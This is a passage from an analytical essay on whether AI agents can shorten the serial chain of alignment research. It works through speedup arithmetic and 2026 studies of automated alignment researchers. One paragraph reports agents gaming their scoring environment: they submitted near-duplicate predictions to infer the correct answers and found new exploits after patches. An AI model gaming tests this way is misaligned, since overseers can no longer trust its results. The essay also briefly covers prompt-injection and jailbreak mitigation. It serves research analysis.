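Ord points out that much recent progress in AI has come from training on problems with answers that a computer can verify, and that performance may level off on problems without such answers. If so, AI would shorten some parts of an alignment chain much more than others. Suppose the chain contains four serial years of turning vague ideas into exact statements and eight of proving things about them. AIs that did only the proofs, 50 times as fast as people, would cut the total from twelve years to just under 4.2, almost all of it spent on making the ideas exact, which a computer can't check. AIs that also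 helped with that part would save more time, but people would have to judge the results at human speed.

Mathematicians can accept a proof before they understand it, and Torres notes that they probably will with the Riemann proof. Understanding takes longer, even with AI assistance. Within two days, Rubinstein had a 265-page guide to the proof, written with three AI systems, but the guide still relied on thirteen unproved hypotheses. Alignment researchers may be able to accept some theorems before understanding them. They would find it harder to do this with a theory of what an AI wants, because someone has to decide whether the theory describes the AI they are about to build.

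### Whether capabilities research speeds up as much

The value of faster alignment research depends on how much capabilities research speeds up too, because the same AIs can do both. In the example below, superintelligence is ten years away at today's pace, and alignment needs eight years of serial research.

| Speedup of capabilities research | Speedup of alignment's chain | Superintelligence arrives | Chain finished |
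|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | After 10 years | After 8 years, in time |
| 5.5 times | 5.5 times | After 1.8 years | After 1.5 years, in time |
| 20 times | 5.5 times | After 6 months | After 1.5 years, too late |
| 5.5 times | 20 times | After 1.8 years | After 5 months, in time |

Equal speedups leave the order unchanged but shrink the margin, from two years to a little over four months in the second row. Anything that doesn't speed up can then decide the outcome. For example, a six-month safety review by people would fit easily into the two-year margin but not into the shorter one.

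Ord expects AI-driven research to speed up capabilities more than it speeds up safety research or the ability of companies and society to respond. He adds that larger jumps between successive models would leave less opportunity to learn from moderately powerful systems. Capabilities researchers can also measure progress more clearly, by whether a model does better on a test, while alignment researchers may have to ask whether the test measures anything meaningful.

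Capabilities research depends heavily on training runs and chips. If one of its steps takes six months of thought and six of experiment, thinking 50 times as fast only cuts the total time by about half. An alignment step with ten months of thought and two of experiment would finish about 5.5 times as fast. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones identifies three things that determine how much AI speeds up a field: the share of the tasks it does, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. In theoretical alignment work, the bottlenecks are weak if the work is limited only by thought, but strong if it is limited by human judgement.

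Evidence about the present is mixed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) estimates that AI progress would sustain itself if each extra point on a general index of AI capabilities raised research effort by about 15 percent. A rough calculation from the last two years puts the effect below that threshold, though probably rising. The paper also cites OpenAI's report that the share of its research computing spent on AI coding grew 100-fold in six months. Neither figure covers alignment, so they cannot show whether alignment or capabilities research is gaining more.

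Companies can influence the comparison by choosing what their AIs work on. A chain of pure thought needs few researchers at a time, so a company that gave alignment only 1 percent of its AI labour could still advance that chain at full speed if it assigned its fastest and most capable AIs to it. If the chain consisted of large experiments, alignment would also need a substantial share of the company's chips and would have to compete for them with the next training run.

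## How much of each unit have automated alignment experiments used?

Anthropic published two studies in 2026 in which AI agents did alignment research with little human help. Both give enough detail to convert the agents' effort into calendar time and researcher-years, and to put an upper limit on how many of their steps could have followed one another.

### Nine agents and a weak teacher

In April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents an open problem called weak-to-strong supervision (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). The problem is a stand-in for supervising AI systems smarter than people, which people may one day have to do. A small, weak model labels training examples, often wrongly, and a stronger model trains on those labels. The aim is for the stronger model to end up much better than the weak one.

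The score is the share of the performance gap that the stronger model recovers. It is zero if the model does no better than its teacher, and 100 percent if it does as well as it would have with correct labels. For example, if the teacher is right 60 percent of the time and the stronger model would be right 80 percent of the time with correct labels, a stronger model that reaches 75 percent has recovered three quarters of the gap.

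The main task was to judge which of two chat replies was better. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23 percent of the gap. The agents recovered 97 percent in five days. They worked a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000.

If a working year has 2,000 hours, the agents used 0.4 researcher-years, or about 89 hours each. They shared results and code, so one agent could continue where another had stopped. Their longest chain of dependent steps could therefore have taken more than 89 hours, but no more than the 120 hours in five days. If the two people worked eight hours a day, they worked 112 hours in total, so the agents used about seven times as much labour in less calendar time. The 0.4 researcher-years measure only how long the agents worked, and an agent may get more or less done in an hour than a person.

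The agents also had a head start because the researchers gave them code for the existing methods. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the study, describes the agents' work as "five further days". If the agents needed that code, reaching 97 percent took twelve days, seven of them at human speed. Nobody tested how well the agents would have done without the code.

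Wen and colleagues gave each of nine agents a different and deliberately vague direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. A second team of nine agents had no assigned directions. It improved more slowly and finished lower because its members soon crowded into a few approaches, a problem economists would call stepping on toes. The vague directions removed much of this problem for the first team. According to Anthropic, the second team still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the people had, which would be a little under 69 percent.

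During development, the researchers also had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, which gave much worse results. The pool again leaned towards a few approaches. Many ideas that sounded sensible also failed, and agents committed to them could not change course after early bad results. Testing ideas written in advance is about the easiest kind of work to divide among thousands of agents. The poor results suggest that the agents gained a good deal from learning as they went, although Wen and colleagues did not confirm this at full scale.

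### Thousands of agents for a few hours

Wen and colleagues write that thousands of agents working in parallel could in principle "compress months of human research into hours". Each training run in their study took up to two hours. If every round of research needs the results of the last and includes a full two-hour run, at most four rounds fit in eight hours, and at most 60 in the study's five days (120 hours), however many agents take part.

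If a thousand agents shared the study's 800 hours, each would have 48 minutes, which is too short to finish a two-hour run. Giving each agent eight hours would cost about $176,000 at the study's price of $22 an hour, but would still allow only four successive rounds of runs.

The limit is not strict, because some runs may have been much shorter and the agents often tested an idea with little compute before training a model on it. If each round took half an hour, sixteen would fit in eight hours. Whether eight hours is enough depends on how many rounds of the human research had to happen in sequence. A person who completes two rounds each working day gets through about 80 in two months. At two hours a round, a large enough team of agents could finish all 80 in eight hours if no more than four had to happen in sequence. If every round depends on the one before, the agents need 160 hours, or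 almost a week. That would still be much faster than two months, but 20 times as long as the remark might lead people to expect.

Wen and colleagues do not say how many earlier results the winning method depended on, though the agents' forum posts and saved code may contain enough information to find out. Thousands of agents might have found the method in a day if it built on only three or four successive results, but they could not have if it built on fifty.

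### From a good score to a useful method

A method that scores well on one dataset may not work as well on others. The agents' best method recovered 94 percent of the gap on mathematics problems and 47 percent on coding problems. Their second-best method recovered 75 percent on mathematics but made the coding results worse.

The researchers then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The model's score rose by half a point, which could have been chance. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues report that it had recovered 78 percent of the gap, not 97. They suspect that they extracted the model's preferences too crudely and that a better attempt might succeed. A second attempt would add a step to the chain, because the researchers could plan it only after the first one failed.

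Some agents also cheated. For example, they could submit the same predictions twice with one answer changed, then infer the correct answer from the change in score. None of the researchers had predicted the cheating, and patching the environment did not stop the agents from finding new ways to cheat. People therefore had to inspect the agents' methods before relying on them. Wen and colleagues spent far less time checking the agents' ideas than they would have needed to think of them, but they expect checking to take longer if agents start to produce ideas that people struggle to understand.

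### Ten failures in two days each

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* tested agents on ten problems rather than one. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth) and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into giving harmful help). Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem for up to 48 hours, or until they stopped making progress. Each agent read the earlier results, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes and got a score before making its next proposal.

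The teams tried between 44 and 221 methods per failure. For all ten failures, the best method on the leaderboard also improved the model's results on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

A team could use at most 240 agent-hours on a failure, or 0.12 researcher-years. With enough chips, all ten teams together could use up to 1.2 researcher-years in the same two days. In 48 hours, one agent could complete at most 96 half-hour training runs in a row. The real number must have been lower, because each benchmark could take up to about half an hour to run, and the agents also had to read, write and get their code approved. If testing took as long as training, there was time for 48 rounds of both. The average agent tried between nine and 44 methods, depending on the failure, and not every method would have depended on the one before.

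Another run was closer to Anthropic's real products than the April study. Chen and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5 to correct all ten failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours and closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect safety score. Anthropic's full alignment training closed 72 percent in the released Opus 4.8. The run resembles one step in the chain Leike described, in which each AI helps align a more capable successor. If every step took 60 hours, the chain would take little calendar time. But the run covered only failures that people already knew how to measure, and the early version had already received some alignment training.

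### One attempt against many

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas. The researchers submitted 30, covering seven of the ten failures, and could spend up to eight hours on each. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do so.

The people had only one attempt. They described a method, which Chen and colleagues implemented, and could not revise it after seeing the score. A team of agents had time for up to twelve sequential training runs in 6.4 hours, and could learn from five agents' results after each run. The agents may therefore have won because they had better ideas, more ideas, or the chance to improve their ideas. Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison, and they add that the agents' figure is somewhat inflated because it is the best of about 150 noisy scores.

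The deception results suggest that refining ideas mattered. The best human idea and the best agent method both worked mainly by training the model to give the same honest answer under pressure as it gives without pressure, and they differed mostly in their refinements. In another test, 30 runs that started from a human idea did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own starting point. Either the human ideas were no better than the agents' own, or the later rounds mattered much more than the first idea.

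It would be fairer to compare the human ideas with the first method each agent proposed, before it had seen any of its scores, because the ideas would then be at equal depth. Chen and colleagues could also let people revise their ideas over as many rounds as the agents had, but this would be slower and more expensive. They paid the researchers $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting chips for training.

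Later rounds may also improve safety less than they improve the scores. Chen and colleagues used simulated conversations to test several of the agents' methods against prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in the material it is reading. On a scale where 10 is the most dangerous, the untrained model scored 8.7, a model trained with a mid-ranked method scored 2.5, and one trained with the top-ranked method scored 2.1. The deception tests also showed almost no gain from the middle of the ranking to the top. A good part of the agents' labour may have been unnecessary, but only four methods were tested for each of the two failures, so it is too early to say that most of it was.

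### When agents have to wait for judgement

Both studies scored methods automatically, so the agents rarely had to wait for a person to decide whether a method was better. Wen and colleagues expect designing such scores to become the main bottleneck. In the August study, people did this work before the 48 hours began. The agents used published benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues accepted each one only after manually checking about 25 examples and 25 model responses.

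A team that worked on a single prompt-injection benchmark developed a method that closed 71 percent of the gap to a perfect score on that benchmark, but the method did not generalize. It closed 2 percent of the gap on a second prompt-injection benchmark and made the model worse on a third.

AI is not yet much help in designing these tests. In November 2026, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* reported that the evaluation group METR had asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff considered none of the resulting evaluations useful. In another task, the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

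Africa anticipated this in March 2026 in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* He argued that AI was rapidly taking over running experiments, but that for at least another 18 months people would have to judge whether a precise question captured the worry behind it. He expected AI to make this judging about twice as fast. Suppose people need six months to turn a worry about deceptive AI into a reliable test, and agents then need two days to find a method that passes it. Doubling the people's speed would save three months, while making the agents infinitely fast would save two days. Africa also guessed that automation of well-defined mathematics might lag 6 to 12 months behind experimental work. The proofs of autumn 2026 make that guess look too cautious, and his 18-month estimate may be as well.

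Researchers also need judgement to choose what to work on. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had ten safety researchers rate 135 AI-written research proposals. They kept 92 pairs in which one researcher was confident that one proposal was clearly better, and estimated that other researchers would agree with that choice 77 percent of the time. In August, the best model they tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researcher's choice 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The other models' scores were too close to 50 percent to rule out guessing, including those of Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

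With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Fable 5 also reached 69 percent on pairs whose proposals answered different questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models tended to give too much weight to how well each one answered it, despite instructions not to.

People found the task hard too. Baig and colleagues found that before researchers discussed the proposals, their preferences matched only 53 percent of the time. The 77 percent applies only to the clearest cases. Each researcher spent about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion. One reader of *TASTE* thought that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

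Errors of judgement accumulate over successive decisions, just as unnoticed faults do. Suppose a project requires ten decisions in a row, each between two proposals that nobody could have written before seeing the result of the previous decision. If agreeing with experienced researchers counts as being right, a judge who is right 77 percent of the time gets all ten right in about 7 percent of projects, and one who is right 60 percent of the time in about 0.6 percent.

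Agents could avoid the decisions by trying both proposals every time, which would require 1,024 versions of the project by the end. This replaces judgement with extra copies, and it works if a reliable score can identify the best version. Anthropic similarly suggests, based on the April study, that many cheap experiments might make up for a lack of research taste. But if no such score exists, a person has to judge the work before the agents can continue, and the wait becomes part of the longest chain.

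In the study by Baig and colleagues, researchers took two and a half hours to rate and discuss 15 proposals. If the agents in the August study had had to wait that long after each half-hour training run, they would have had time for 16 rounds in 48 hours instead of 96, even with the panel meeting day and night. A panel working eight hours a day could have met at most six times. More panels could rate more proposals at once, but they would still have to wait for the agents to produce each result.

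Models do much better at choosing what to try next when each experiment gives them a result to learn from. Jaffe and Sherburn found that, with such feedback, the best model matched the experts using less than half the chip time, and an average run cost about a thirtieth as much. People may therefore be needed mainly where results are slow or hard to interpret.

Chen and colleagues worry especially about slow results, because some failures may appear only after an AI has worked on a task for days, and each test would then take days too. If a round took three days, 96 rounds would take more than nine months, no matter how many agents were used. Chen and colleagues suggest training models to predict the results of experiments, so agents can skip the unpromising ones. Without something like this, they expect alignment to improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

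### Changing only the number of agents

Neither Anthropic study isolates the effect of team size. Chen and colleagues used teams of five, eight and twelve agents in different experiments, but they also changed the models, the scoring or the time limit.

The twelve-agent teams worked for seven days on ten failures at once, in much larger models than those in the main experiments. Each team had 2,016 agent-hours, or about one researcher-year. The team working on the larger of the two models found its best method after 88 hours. It submitted 112 more methods over the remaining 80 hours, but none was better, so almost half a researcher-year produced no visible gain. The other team was still improving on the last day. A team can stop improving because it has too many members or because the easy gains are gone, and these runs don't show which explanation is right. Six agents might have got just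 as far in the same 88 hours or needed twice as long.

Another test stopped the agents from seeing each other's results. Five agents working on sycophancy normally closed 23 percent of the gap to a perfect score with their first 150 methods, but closed 17 percent without shared results. The 150 methods then formed five separate searches of about 30 each, so no chain of methods could pass from one agent to another. The drop may show the value of a longer chain, or only that the agents repeated each other's work. It may also be chance, since Chen and colleagues ran each version once. A version without internet access reached 29 percent, and losing the internet is unlikely to have helped that much.

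The studies also had different results on whether agents should start in different places. Distinct directions helped greatly in the April study. In August, Chen and colleagues gave each of a team's five agents a different human idea for preventing jailbreaks, and repeated this seven times. These teams did no better than teams without any human idea, and within about 20 methods their agents had settled on the same kind of solution. The benefit of extra agents may therefore vary a lot between alignment problems, in which case a single parallelization exponent for the whole field would be misleading.

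Trammell proposed an experiment in which increasingly large groups of agents work for the same fixed time. This would measure the effect directly, but nobody appears to have published such an experiment for alignment yet. A useful variation would keep the total labour constant and change how it is divided between agents and hours. The table shows such divisions for 960 agent-hours of weak-to-strong research, assuming each training run takes two hours.

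| Agents | Hours each | Most training runs in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 120 | 60 |
| 40 | 24 | 12 |
| 160 | 6 | 3 |
| 480 | 2 | 1 |

If 480 agents did as well in two hours as eight did in five days, the problem would need very little serial depth. If the large teams did worse, the reason could be either too little serial depth or poor coordination. The experimenters could repeat the test once with better coordination and once with a smaller model that trains in half an hour, which would allow four times as many runs in sequence. The change that helped the large teams more would indicate what had held them back. At the April study's price, the four teams in the table would cost about $84,000 in total.
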